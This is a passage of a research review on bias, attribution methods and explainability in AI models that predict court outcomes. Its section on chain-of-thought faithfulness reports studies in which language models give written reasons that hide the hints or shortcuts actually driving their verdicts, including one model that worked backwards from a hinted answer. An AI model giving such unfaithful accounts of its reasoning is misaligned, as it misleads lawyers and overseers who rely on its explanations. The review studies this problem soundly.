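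Chalkidis and colleagues then tried five ways of training a model to close the gaps, including the adversarial method that did so badly on the Supreme Court opinions, but none worked consistently. One method, Group DRO, gives the most weight in training to whichever group the model currently does worst on. For the three Swiss languages, it raised the lowest score from 65.0 to 69.9. For Swiss areas of law, it reduced the spread between the scores from 9.6 to 5.6, but the average fell from 69.4 to 57.5, and even the lowest score fell, from 56.9 to 52.6. Adversarial training on the sex of Chinese defendants lowered the average from 60.2 to 53.3 and slightly widened a gap that was already very small.

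### Changing one attribute at a time

JudiFair, the dataset in *LLMs on Trial*, measures treatment more directly. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed 65 attributes one at a time, including the defendant's sex, the victim's religion and the judge's savings, which produced 177,100 versions of the case facts. They told 16 language models to act as the judge and set a prison term in months.

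Their first measure, inconsistency, is the share of judgments in which changing one attribute changes the sentence. The main experiment used 15 of the models at the setting that makes answers least random. Inconsistency ranged from 7.5% to 59%, with a median of 17%.

Inconsistent sentences may go up as often as down, so the second measure, bias, looks for a consistent direction. For each attribute the researchers fitted

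ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × (attribute changed) + β + ε

where β is a separate constant for each original judgment, so that the equation compares versions of the same case. If α is 0.05, the change makes sentences about 5% longer. The researchers counted how many of 96 attribute values had a statistically significant α. At their 10% threshold, chance alone would produce about ten. Fourteen of the 15 models had between 19 and 39, clearly more than chance. Where sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and people with rural household registration tended to receive longer ones. Earlier studies found the same tendencies in real courts. But sexual orientation also affected some models' sentences, and Chinese judgments rarely record it, so court records can't be the only source of these biases.

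The third measure, unequal error, is whether the model's predicted sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. A model can be biased without having unequal error. In the researchers' example, the real sentence is 150 months for everyone, and a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The model is biased, but its error is 50 months for both. All but one of the 15 models had significant unequal error. This measure is harder to interpret because the real sentence was given to the original defendant, and no court sentenced the altered version.

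*LLMs on Trial* finds that models with smaller errors had more biases, and interprets this as a trade-off in which a model that learns the patterns of real sentencing also learns its prejudices. The evidence for this trade-off is weak. Across the 15 models, the correlation between average error and the number of biases is −0.70, but it weakens to −0.42 and is no longer significant without LFM 40B, which had by far the largest errors and the fewest biases. LFM 40B was also the most erratic model, changing its sentence in 59% of comparisons, and a consistent bias is harder to detect in erratic answers. The measure also counts detectable biases without accounting for their size.

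The LJPCHECK tests provide some independent support. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models shorten the sentence when the defendant surrenders voluntarily, as they should, and whether they keep it the same when only the defendant's sex changes. NeurJudge made the fewest mistakes on surrender, failing 35% of those tests, compared with 50% to 59% for the other four models. But it did worst on sex, failing 19% of the tests on prison terms, while the best model failed 3%. The same pattern held for other mitigating facts and for ethnicity and education, so a model that responds more to relevant details apparently also responds more to details it should ignore.

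JudiFair is also limited to Chinese criminal law, and most of the models it tests are small or mid-sized and date from 2024 or January 2025. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) calls JudiFair the first large-scale benchmark of judicial fairness but also notes the restriction to China. The method may exaggerate some effects, because real judgments don't mention that the presiding judge is a Buddhist or has no savings, and a model may treat such a sentence as a sign that the fact matters.

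### Newer language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented cases from ten fields. Swapping names or other demographic details, such as "James Smith" for "Jamal Washington", changed the decision in 2.2% of cases, compared with 5% after trivial edits such as a change of punctuation. In criminal justice, the rate for demographic swaps was close to zero. Changing the prestige of a source, for example from Harvard to a community college, altered 5.8% of decisions overall and 2.8% in criminal justice.

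This result is more encouraging than JudiFair's, but the two tests measure different things. The newer models chose from a fixed set of answers, so the test would have missed an increase from 36 to 40 months. Each model also received only ten cases on demographic changes in criminal justice. A model that changed its decision 20% of the time would have about a one in nine chance of showing no change in ten cases. The results pooled over all the models are more reliable, but they are weak evidence about any one model. Basu and Chakraborty also built 300 cases from the records of real defendants in a US dataset. GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often on those cases than the 11 models together had on the invented cases.

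Irrelevant details other than race and sex can also influence sentencing. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared language models with people and found that the models were less influenced by prestige but showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they have been wronged. Results varied between models and between runs of the same model, and the study concluded that language models should not yet be used to assist judges.

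### Forecasting a biased court

In the example of the Greens and Blues, if a Green defendant asks a lawyer about the risk of jail, the right answer is 60%. A model that predicted 50% because the facts are the same for everyone would be fairer to Greens but would mispredict the court's decisions. If a judge treated the 60% as a reason to jail the defendant, the judge would repeat the discrimination that produced the figure. An accurate forecast of biased decisions has to reproduce the bias, so a defendant can properly rely on a prediction that should not influence a judge.

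Using such a model to decide cases could also make the bias harder to undo, because its decisions would enter the next set of training data. If the model gave labels instead of probabilities, the new data would contain a wider gap than the old.

The same model can be valuable when used for oversight. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from a US city to forecast what would happen at the next hearing, such as a guilty plea or a decision on bail. They kept race, sex and age in the data to study how the courts behave, and they write that nobody should use the model to make or influence a decision about a defendant.

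One use of a predictive model is to find failures in procedure by checking confident forecasts that turn out wrong. In a domestic violence case, the model gave a 99.5% probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim, but the court issued no order. According to the clerk's notes, this was because the court had received no information about the victim.

Rosen and Culotta tested how race affected the forecasts by changing it while keeping everything else in the record fixed. The average probability moved by 0.0009, compared with 0.0032 for the number of earlier cases. The model was somewhat more likely to predict that the court would find probable cause, meaning enough evidence to proceed, when the defendant was Black. Removing race, sex and age lowered micro-F1 from 0.572 to 0.568, less than the normal variation between test runs.

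Rosen and Culotta take this as evidence that the model relies more on the case than on the person. But it doesn't show that the courts ignored race. A model can predict well without an attribute either because the attribute never mattered or because other inputs act as proxies for it. Here, the remaining inputs included earlier charges, the courtroom and the clerk's notes. If police arrest one group more readily, the number of earlier cases will carry part of that difference into the forecast, even though a criminal record is usually lawful to consider. Changing race while holding the record fixed can't detect this.

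### Who the judge is

A defendant's chances may also depend on which judge hears the case. The judge's identity is therefore useful for forecasting the decision, but it is not a valid ground for it, since two judges applying the same law to the same facts should reach the same result.

*The Judge Variable* cites a 2020 study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling, which predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' identities alone. These identities also reveal which state the complaint is against, because the judge elected for that state normally sits on the case. The result therefore need not mean that some judges are more sympathetic to applicants.

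Bail hearings offer a better comparison, because many judges handle similar cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined decisions on personal bonds, which let a defendant go home on a promise to return. It compared each decision with one the same judge made in a similar case and one a different judge made in a similar case. Different judges made the same decision about 50% of the time, and 60% at most, while each judge matched his or her own earlier decisions at least about 60% of the time. The paired cases may have differed in ways the data didn't record, but that would lower both figures, so it doesn't easily explain why judges agree with themselves more than with each other.

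France has made much of this research risky. Article 33 of its March 2019 justice reform law forbids reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The penalty can reach five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiles of judges could expose them to pressure and encourage litigants to choose their court strategically.

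Those dangers are real, especially where only wealthy litigants can afford the analysis. But if two judges treat similar defendants differently, deleting the judges' names leaves the difference in place and makes it harder to find. A model trained on anonymous judgments learns an average across judges that may be wrong for every one of them. *The Judge Variable* argues for studying the judge's identity as a predictor instead of removing it as noise.

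### Why keep protected attributes?

The same argument applies to race and sex. Measuring a gap between two groups requires knowing who belongs to each. Walia and colleagues needed the police reports that recorded race to show that California's redaction leaves clues to it. Chalkidis and colleagues had to infer the sex of Strasbourg applicants from pronouns and similar words, and left out those they couldn't classify.

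The attribute can also help correct a model. Suppose the developer trains on both group and district. Since the group explains the whole difference in jail rates, the model gives the district no weight. For each new defendant, the developer then ignores the real group and averages the predictions for a Green and a Blue: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%. Everyone receives the same prediction, which removes the 12.8-point gap that remained after deletion. This correction is impossible if the developer deletes the group before training, because the model then uses the district as a proxy for it.

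This correction needs a complete record of the legally relevant facts. If one group had committed more serious offences and the data didn't show it, the correction would remove a lawful difference. The data also don't establish that 50% is the right figure. If the courts sentenced the Blues properly and were too harsh on the Greens, the figure should be 40%. The right figure depends on what the law requires, which can't be determined from past decisions when those decisions are in doubt.

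California hides race from the prosecutor who decides on the charge, but defendants may also need records of it to contest the result. Under the state's Racial Justice Act of 2020, they can challenge a conviction or sentence with statistics showing that courts in the county punish people of their race more severely for similar conduct, without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) tests whether language models can help prepare such evidence.

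Keeping the data exposes people to other harms. Rosen and Culotta did not release their court records, although the records are public, because a bulk copy would let others link defendants, victims and witnesses across cases and would preserve convictions that defendants have a right to have erased. They published their code with an artificial dataset in the same format, so other researchers can check the method but not the findings about the city's courts.

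## Do highlighted passages show why a classifier decided?

A lawyer who suspects that a prediction depends on a defendant's district, or on the word "represented", will want to know which parts of the text produced it. Researchers usually answer with a highlighted copy of the text. Attribution scores estimate how much each word or paragraph contributed to the model's output, and the passages with the highest scores get the strongest highlights. The several methods for computing these scores often pick out different words.

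### Three ways to score a word

The quickest way to highlight passages is to reuse a network's attention weights, as Chalkidis and colleagues did in 2019 when they found high weights on "Kharkiv". In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether such weights show which words matter. In one negative film review, they shifted the high weight on "waste" to other words, including "was", without changing anything else in the network, and the prediction stayed the same. Across a range of tasks, the average rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings.

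Their recurrent networks read a text in sequence, so the vector for "was" may already contain information about "waste". In simpler networks without this mixing, the correlation was 0.48 to 0.84. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the substitute weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test. But a lawyer who asks whether "Kharkiv" affected the prediction means explanation in a narrow sense. For that purpose, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends methods designed to score the input directly.

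Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed one such method, integrated gradients. It compares the text x with a baseline x′ that stands for missing information, such as a text whose word vectors contain only zeros. The score of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. Suppose F rises with the number of times a text mentions a beating, but only up to one mention, so that F(x) = min(x, 1). In a text with two mentions, a third would change nothing. The ordinary gradient is therefore 0, and the beating appears not to matter. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path from zero mentions to two. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This is the full difference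 between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. With several inputs, the scores always add up to that difference.

Occlusion is simpler. As in Chen and colleagues' masking test on LEGAL-BERT, the program removes words and records how far the output falls. Take the sentence "In Kharkiv, officers allegedly beat the applicant, who had concussion and bruises", with invented figures:

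| Words removed | Probability of a violation | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| "In Kharkiv" | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "allegedly" | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| "beat" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "concussion" | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "bruises" | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| "concussion and bruises" | 0.65 | 0.25 |

"Allegedly" has a negative score because it counts against a violation. Removing either injury alone barely changes the output, because the other makes up for it, but removing both has a large effect. A tool that removed only single words would miss this. The shortened sentence may also be unlike anything in the training data, which can change the output by itself.

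Methods can disagree even when each is applied correctly. Suppose a violation requires both an injury and police custody, and the model's output is the smaller of the two amounts of evidence, which are 1 for the injury and 3 for custody. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to compare integrated gradients with the Shapley method. Integrated gradients gives the injury a score of 1 and custody 0. The Shapley method, which averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, gives each 0.5. Occlusion would give each a score of 1, because removing either reduces the output to zero. A lawyer would want to know that both elements are necessary, and here only the occlusion scores show this.

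### Faithful, plausible and legally sound

The high score for "In Kharkiv" in the table is faithful, because removing those words changes the model's answer. But a human rights lawyer wouldn't mark them, and they aren't a legal reason for the outcome. Studies often merge three separate questions: whether a highlight is faithful to the model, whether it matches an expert's choice, and whether it states a legal reason.

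The faithful highlight reveals the model's shortcut. Suppose another tool highlights "beat", "concussion" and "bruises" for the same model, perhaps because its developers adjusted it until lawyers liked the results. A lawyer would approve of this highlight and never learn that the prediction depends heavily on the city. Agreement with experts therefore can't show that an attribution method is faithful. Such agreement can help evaluate a model, but only if the method is already known to be faithful.

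A highlighted passage is not by itself a reason for the decision, even if the classifier relied on it and an expert would have chosen it. "Concussion" supports a violation only together with a rule about when the state is responsible for injuries in custody and a finding that the injury wasn't an accident, such as a fall down the stairs. A language model can write out such a rule, but its explanation, like a highlight, may not reflect how it reached its decision.

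### Testing the methods with planted shortcuts

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model relies on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) solved this by adding examples to collections of film reviews and online comments in which invented tokens determined the label, whatever the text said. In one version a single token determined the label, and in another the order of two tokens did. The trained models were almost 100% accurate on new texts where only the planted tokens gave the answer, while models trained without them were 50% accurate. A faithful method should therefore rank the planted tokens highest.

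The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted ones, for short film reviews. LSTM is a recurrent network, older than BERT.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
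| Integrated gradients, masked or unknown words as baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

LIME hides many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results. Gradient size was the best method for BERT but found only about half of the ordered pairs in the LSTM. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline missed most of the planted tokens in BERT, although the formula guarantees that the scores add up correctly.

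This weakens some of the evidence about legal models. In 2022, Santosh and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the paragraphs that most influenced a BERT model of Strasbourg cases, then compared them with an expert's selection. The poor agreement they found could be partly due to the method. However, the planted shortcuts were only one or two tokens long, and a method that misses individual tokens might still do better at scoring whole paragraphs.

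Newer models have the same problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares highlighting methods on large language models that classify film reviews. For one favourable review, the paper's own method highlighted "engrossing" and "never boring". For a negative one, some other methods highlighted isolated words such as "positive" and missed the phrase that made the review negative. This omission makes their highlights less convincing, but it doesn't show whether the model used the phrase.

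### Paragraphs in Strasbourg cases

Developers can build a model that selects passages and predicts only from those, instead of explaining a prediction after it is made. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) did this with 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*. Their model scores each paragraph of the facts between 0 and 1, discards those below 0.5 and predicts from the rest. Training penalises it for keeping much more or less than 30% of the paragraphs, and for choosing paragraphs that work no better than a random selection.

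The model predicted which articles the applicant had invoked, not which ones the state had violated, so the selected paragraphs can at best show why a case looks like a complaint about torture, not why the complaint succeeded.

The best version had a micro-F1 of 72.8 with all the paragraphs and 70.5 with only the selected ones, so the selection was nearly sufficient. But it still scored 55.9 with only the rejected paragraphs, compared with 30.8 for random guessing, so those paragraphs alone gave the model about 60% of its advantage over guessing. The selection also may not be entirely faithful. The network lets paragraphs exchange information before it discards any, so a selected paragraph can carry content from a rejected one, as Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge.

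An expert on the Court marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases, which Santosh and colleagues later reused. On average, the expert had also marked 54% of the model's top paragraphs, compared with 35% of randomly chosen ones. The model tended to treat any mention of a medical examination as support for Article 3, on torture, and an appeal to a higher court as support for Article 5, on liberty. Training the model to select the paragraphs that the Court refers to in its reasoning did not improve the agreement, which was 51%.

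Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, compared explanations of a model's predictions with the paragraphs the Court referred to. They tested integrated gradients and a contrastive method, which looks for the paragraphs that separate the predicted outcome from an alternative. No correlation with the Court's references was above 0.094. One child custody case shows why even a good match would not amount to a reason. The model correctly predicted that the trial had been fair. The contrastive method ranked highest a paragraph about the father's failure to submit documents, which supports that result and which the Court also cited. It ranked second a paragraph about the other parent's refusal to cooperate, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as supporting the opposite result.

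### Swiss judgments and the name of the lower court

*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) separates these two directions. Three legal experts labelled passages in 108 Swiss Federal Supreme Court cases, written in German, French and Italian, as supporting the judgment, opposing it or neutral. The researchers then removed one to four sentences with the same label from each test case. If the model's confidence fell, they counted the sentences as supporting its prediction, and if it rose, as opposing it.

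The best F1 scores for supporting passages were only 48.5 in French, 27.0 in German and 19.7 in Italian, and no score for opposing passages was above 4. The study concludes that the models do not align well with legal experts. However, the low scores are partly due to the scoring method, which counts only the direction of the change. A sentence is therefore neutral only if removing it changes nothing at all, which rarely happens in a neural network. Nearly nine in ten of the German test items were neutral, so the models had little chance of a high score.

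The differences between languages are also misleading. Judging from the label counts in the test set, labelling every item "supporting" would have scored about 56 in French, 18 in German and 4 in Italian. The French models, which seem the best, did worse than that, while the best Italian model did much better.

In German and French, the models that predicted outcomes best did not agree best with the experts on supporting passages. The French model with the highest macro-F1 for outcomes (71.8) had the lowest score for supporting passages (40.2). In Italian, one model came first on both measures.

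A second test avoids the scoring problem. The facts of a Swiss appeal include the name of the lower court that decided the case. Santosh and colleagues replaced only this name with that of another court. The name is about seven words out of 350 and is no reason to allow or dismiss an appeal. Yet the swap changed confidence by an average of 1.3 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the model, language and direction. In the worst case, it changed nearly 5% of predictions from approval to dismissal.

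Swapping the lower court gives more direct evidence of a shortcut than a highlight does, because it changes one legally irrelevant detail and measures the result. The prediction should stay the same, so nobody has to decide which passages an expert would prefer. Some swaps may have produced odd texts, such as a tax dispute from a court that doesn't hear tax cases, and this could explain part of the change in predictions. The test also requires someone to suspect beforehand that the classifier relies on the lower court.

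### Which earlier cases does a model rely on?

Lawyers justify an outcome by comparing the case with earlier ones. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, therefore looked for explanations in the training cases instead of the input text. The ideal test would be to remove one training case, retrain the model and see how its error on a new case changes. With over 8,000 training cases this would take too long, so they estimated the effect with influence functions:

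influence(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is the old case and z′ is the new one. ℓ is the model's error on a case, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of that error with respect to the model's weights. H describes how the total training error curves as the weights change. An old case has a large influence if adjusting the weights to fit it better would noticeably change the error on the new case.

They compared these scores with the precedents that the Strasbourg judges cite, and with a wider list of all earlier cases in which applicants had invoked the same articles. They also separated precedents the Court applied, reaching the same outcome, from those it distinguished, reaching a different one. The highest correlation was 0.18, for earlier successful claims on the wider list that had the same outcome as the new case. No correlation for cited cases was above 0.013. Correlations for distinguished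 cases were all between −0.026 and 0.020, which fits the models' difficulty with rejected claims such as *Wetjen*.

The figure for cited cases is low partly because such cases are so rare. Valvoda and Cotterell counted 2,012 pairs in which the Court cited and applied an earlier successful claim, against 643,377 pairs on the wider list. If the correlation covers at least as many pairs as the wider list, even a model that ranked every cited case first would reach only about 0.10. The figure of 0.18 is weaker evidence of legal reasoning than it seems, because in any classifier that learns topics and violation rates, old cases about the same article with the same label will tend to reduce the error on a new one.

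Here, too, models that predicted outcomes better did not reliably agree more with precedent. The model with the highest F1 (0.68) had an overall correlation with precedent of 0.085, compared with 0.137 for the model with the lowest F1 (0.64). Valvoda and Cotterell suggest making a model explicitly retrieve precedents before it predicts, so that a lawyer can check which ones it used.

### Legal concepts inside the model

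Staliūnaitė and colleagues also searched inside LEGAL-BERT for legal concepts that experts had marked in earlier datasets. For each concept, they altered the model's internal numbers until a linear classifier could no longer detect it. If the model relies on the concept, its predictions should then get worse. None of the changes in outcome prediction was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that such models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning.

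The evidence for this is thin. For many of the concepts, the linear classifier had an F1 of zero before the erasure, so there may have been nothing to erase. The largest reported fall in outcome prediction was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be serious if real, but the sets of annotated cases were small. Wang and colleagues' later work on Qwen3-8B is stronger evidence in one respect, because changing the model's internal numbers reversed verdicts.

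Recent interpretability research often uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, such as self-defence, and a researcher can turn it up or down and see how the output changes. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a claim about a feature is useful only if an experiment could prove it wrong and if it holds for new kinds of input. They cite a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found in chat conversations but which did not carry over to ordinary web text. A feature that seems to represent "ill-treatment" in finished Strasbourg judgments could likewise behave differently on a pending application.

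Attribution scores for these features have the same weakness as those for words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared such scores with the effect of changing 116 features. SHAP (a version of the Shapley method) and integrated gradients gave some indication of how much a feature mattered, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28. But they did not reliably show whether the feature pushed the output up or down, and a lawyer reading an explanation needs to know at least which side a fact favours.

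### When experts disagree

Most comparisons between models and experts rely on a single set of expert markings. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two specialists in human rights law to mark the same 40 Strasbourg cases. The specialists saw the facts and the articles the applicant had invoked. For each of the 76 pairs of case and article, they predicted the outcome and marked the words that supported their prediction.

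Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The first expert marked about 18% of the words and the second about 13%, so even if both had marked at random, they would have agreed on about 74% of words, mostly ones that neither had marked. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. At the average, the first expert also marked about 40% of the words the second expert marked, compared with 18% expected by chance.

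Some of the disagreement came from how the task was set up. Article 6, on fair trial, covers many separate rights, and the experts weren't told which one the applicant had invoked. Their average kappa was 0.15 for that article and 0.26 for the others. They also agreed less on longer cases. Two lawyers may also highlight the same facts and still disagree about the result. Xu and colleagues report that agreement on which words to highlight was higher when the two predictions differed (0.34 against 0.23), though their description of how they coded the predictions implies that it was higher when the predictions matched.

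The three Swiss experts agreed far more closely than the Strasbourg pair. On the German cases, the words that both experts in a pair marked made up 64% to 82% of the words that either marked, compared with roughly 20% for the Strasbourg pair. The Swiss figures include the names of lower courts, which are easy to identify. More importantly, the Swiss experts had read the whole judgment, including the court's reasoning, so they were identifying what the court had relied on, while the Strasbourg experts had to decide for themselves what mattered.

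Xu and colleagues then used integrated gradients to compare six models with the experts. The models' agreement with the first expert had a kappa of 0.11 to 0.12, and with the second, 0.09 to 0.10. These values are far below 1, which would be perfect agreement, but they are nearly half the kappa between the experts themselves. Giving the models the text of the relevant article raised their macro-F1 from about 75 to about 81 but barely changed their agreement with the experts.

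A score against one expert is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a second expert would have scored. The 54% in the study of paragraph selection might be poor, or it might be close to what another lawyer would achieve. A small improvement may mean only that the model matches one person's habits more closely. But disagreement about which relevant facts matter most doesn't make every choice acceptable. Two lawyers may disagree about whether a medical report or a witness statement decides a case, but neither would choose a paragraph number. With several experts, researchers could check how much of the text a model highlights was marked by none of them.

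### Accurate details and misplaced trust

Readers also have to draw the right conclusion from an explanation. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. Its only rule was to predict that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

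The researchers recruited 83 people online and showed each eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. All the added information was true, but none of it revealed the rule.

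People in the third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the group with the least information. That group rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 out of 7 on average, while each of the others rated it at 4.8. Ratings for gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Nobody in any group worked out the full rule, but 12 of the 28 people with the least information raised problems of race or gender, more than in either of the other groups.

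The participants were not lawyers judging a court case, the data was a table instead of a text, and the rule was cruder than anything a trained model is likely to learn, so the size of the effect may be different for lawyers who read highlighted judgments. But some participants explained the model's predictions with grades and test scores that the model ignored, and a judgment is full of facts that could be used in the same way. Someone who reads about a concussion next to a prediction of "violation" can easily take the concussion as the reason, even if the model relied on the city.

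In the experiment, the profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail. A legal tool that lists similar past cases with the court's decisions would hide its own errors in the same way. The tool would be more informative if it showed what the model predicted in those cases, and how its prediction for the present case changes when someone replaces the city or the lower court.

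## Do language models' written reasons show how they decided?

A language model can write an argument that states the rule, applies it to the facts and reaches a verdict, whereas a highlight can only point to words. The argument resembles a court's reasons, and a lawyer can read it without knowing anything about attribution scores. But the argument can be sound even if something else, such as a shortcut, determined the verdict.

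### Two routes from the facts to the verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then selects one and adds it to the text. If the user asks for reasons first, the model writes them before the verdict. Researchers call these written reasons a chain of thought, and newer "reasoning" models produce one without being asked.

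The facts can therefore affect the verdict through the written argument or directly, because the model computes its last line from both the argument and the original facts. Suppose a model has learned to associate "Kharkiv" with violations. It may favour "violation" from the first line of the facts, and then write that a state must explain injuries in custody, that the applicant had concussion and bruises, and that the government explained neither. Each sentence could be correct, yet the same model might have ruled for the government if the police station had been in another city. If the model gives its verdict before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the verdict.

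Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it doesn't describe every computation. They also want the steps to be sound, for example by following logic or legal rules, but concede that this isn't strictly necessary, because an explanation that accurately reports bad reasoning is still faithful.

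### Changing the prompt or the reasoning

Researchers can't read a model's motives, so they change something and see what happens to the verdict and the reasons.

| Change | Sign that the reasons are unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Replace an irrelevant fact, such as the city | The verdict changes, but the reasons don't mention the city |
| Add a hint, such as "the answer is C" | The model switches to C and gives other reasons for it |
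| Reverse a step, such as "the injuries occurred in custody" | The verdict stays the same |
| Cut the reasoning short or leave it out | The verdict stays the same |

Changing a fact or planting a hint can reveal an influence that a model's written reasons omit. If the verdict stays the same after researchers edit or cut the reasoning, that can show that the written steps had no influence on it. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence in an easy case, because the model may be able to reach the right answer from the facts alone.

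Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position in later questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the order. Later reasoning models did somewhat better in tests with planted hints, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioning the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

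In another test, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4. The researchers traced its internal activity and found that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A lawyer who tells a model which side she represents may be giving it a similar hint.

Barez and colleagues also note Zaman and Srivastava's objection that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a model may omit the hint and still describe other factors that affected its answer. The written steps can also affect the answer, since models often solve problems with them that they fail without them.

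A newer approach tracks the answer inside the model while it writes. According to *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026), Li and colleagues (2026) studied nine models on seven general benchmarks. They found that the answer a model had committed to internally matched its explicit answer at only 61.9% of steps.

### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu and colleagues applied these methods to law, testing seven downloadable models with 8 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal authority in the question. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical correspondence without consent. The researchers ask the model in one prompt whether this violated Article 8, on private life, and in another whether it violated Article 3, on torture. The model must name the authority it relies on and then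 give a verdict.

Sadhu and colleagues found that language models named the correct authority in 67% to 100% of their answers across four datasets. But the models' verdicts changed with the authority in only 30% to 77% of Strasbourg and US Supreme Court cases. They conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. The gap between naming an authority and depending on it remained in their best-effort reproduction of a model trained specifically for legal reasoning.

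The percentages are hard to interpret because even a perfect model would not necessarily change its verdict every time. Each sample had 15 cases where the right answer was yes and 15 where it was no. If the substitute authority never applied, a perfect model would change its verdict only in the 15 "yes" cases, or 50% of the time. In the comparison of Articles 8 and 3, six models had rates of 31% to 59%, and the confidence interval excluded 50% for only one of them. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that two authorities can rightly lead to the same verdict, and report that the gap persists when they control for this.

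When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8, 14% to 23% of the verdicts changed, even though the legal question was the same. Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to the article therefore comes from their instability when a question is reworded.

Researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" in CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions about what a cited case decided. No model changed its answers more than 22% of the time, and one never did. The surrounding passage is usually enough to answer the question, so this is hardly a fault. But if a model writes that its answer follows from a particular precedent, and gives the same answer when the precedent's name is replaced, the name didn't produce the answer.

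FACET, a 2026 test, changes the facts of US tort cases and checks whether a model updates the factors it gives as reasons. Models updated moderately standard factors but not the most standard ones. This may be because they recite the textbook factors whatever the facts are.

All of this is early evidence. Each comparison used about 30 cases, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

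### Breaking a verdict into word interactions

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, examined how the words of a case combine to produce the model's verdict, without considering its written reasons. Two senior lawyers picked ten informative phrases in each case. The researchers then hid every possible combination of these phrases, creating 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the case, and recorded how strongly the model favoured the judgment in each.

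The effect of a set of phrases S beyond the effects of its smaller subsets is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

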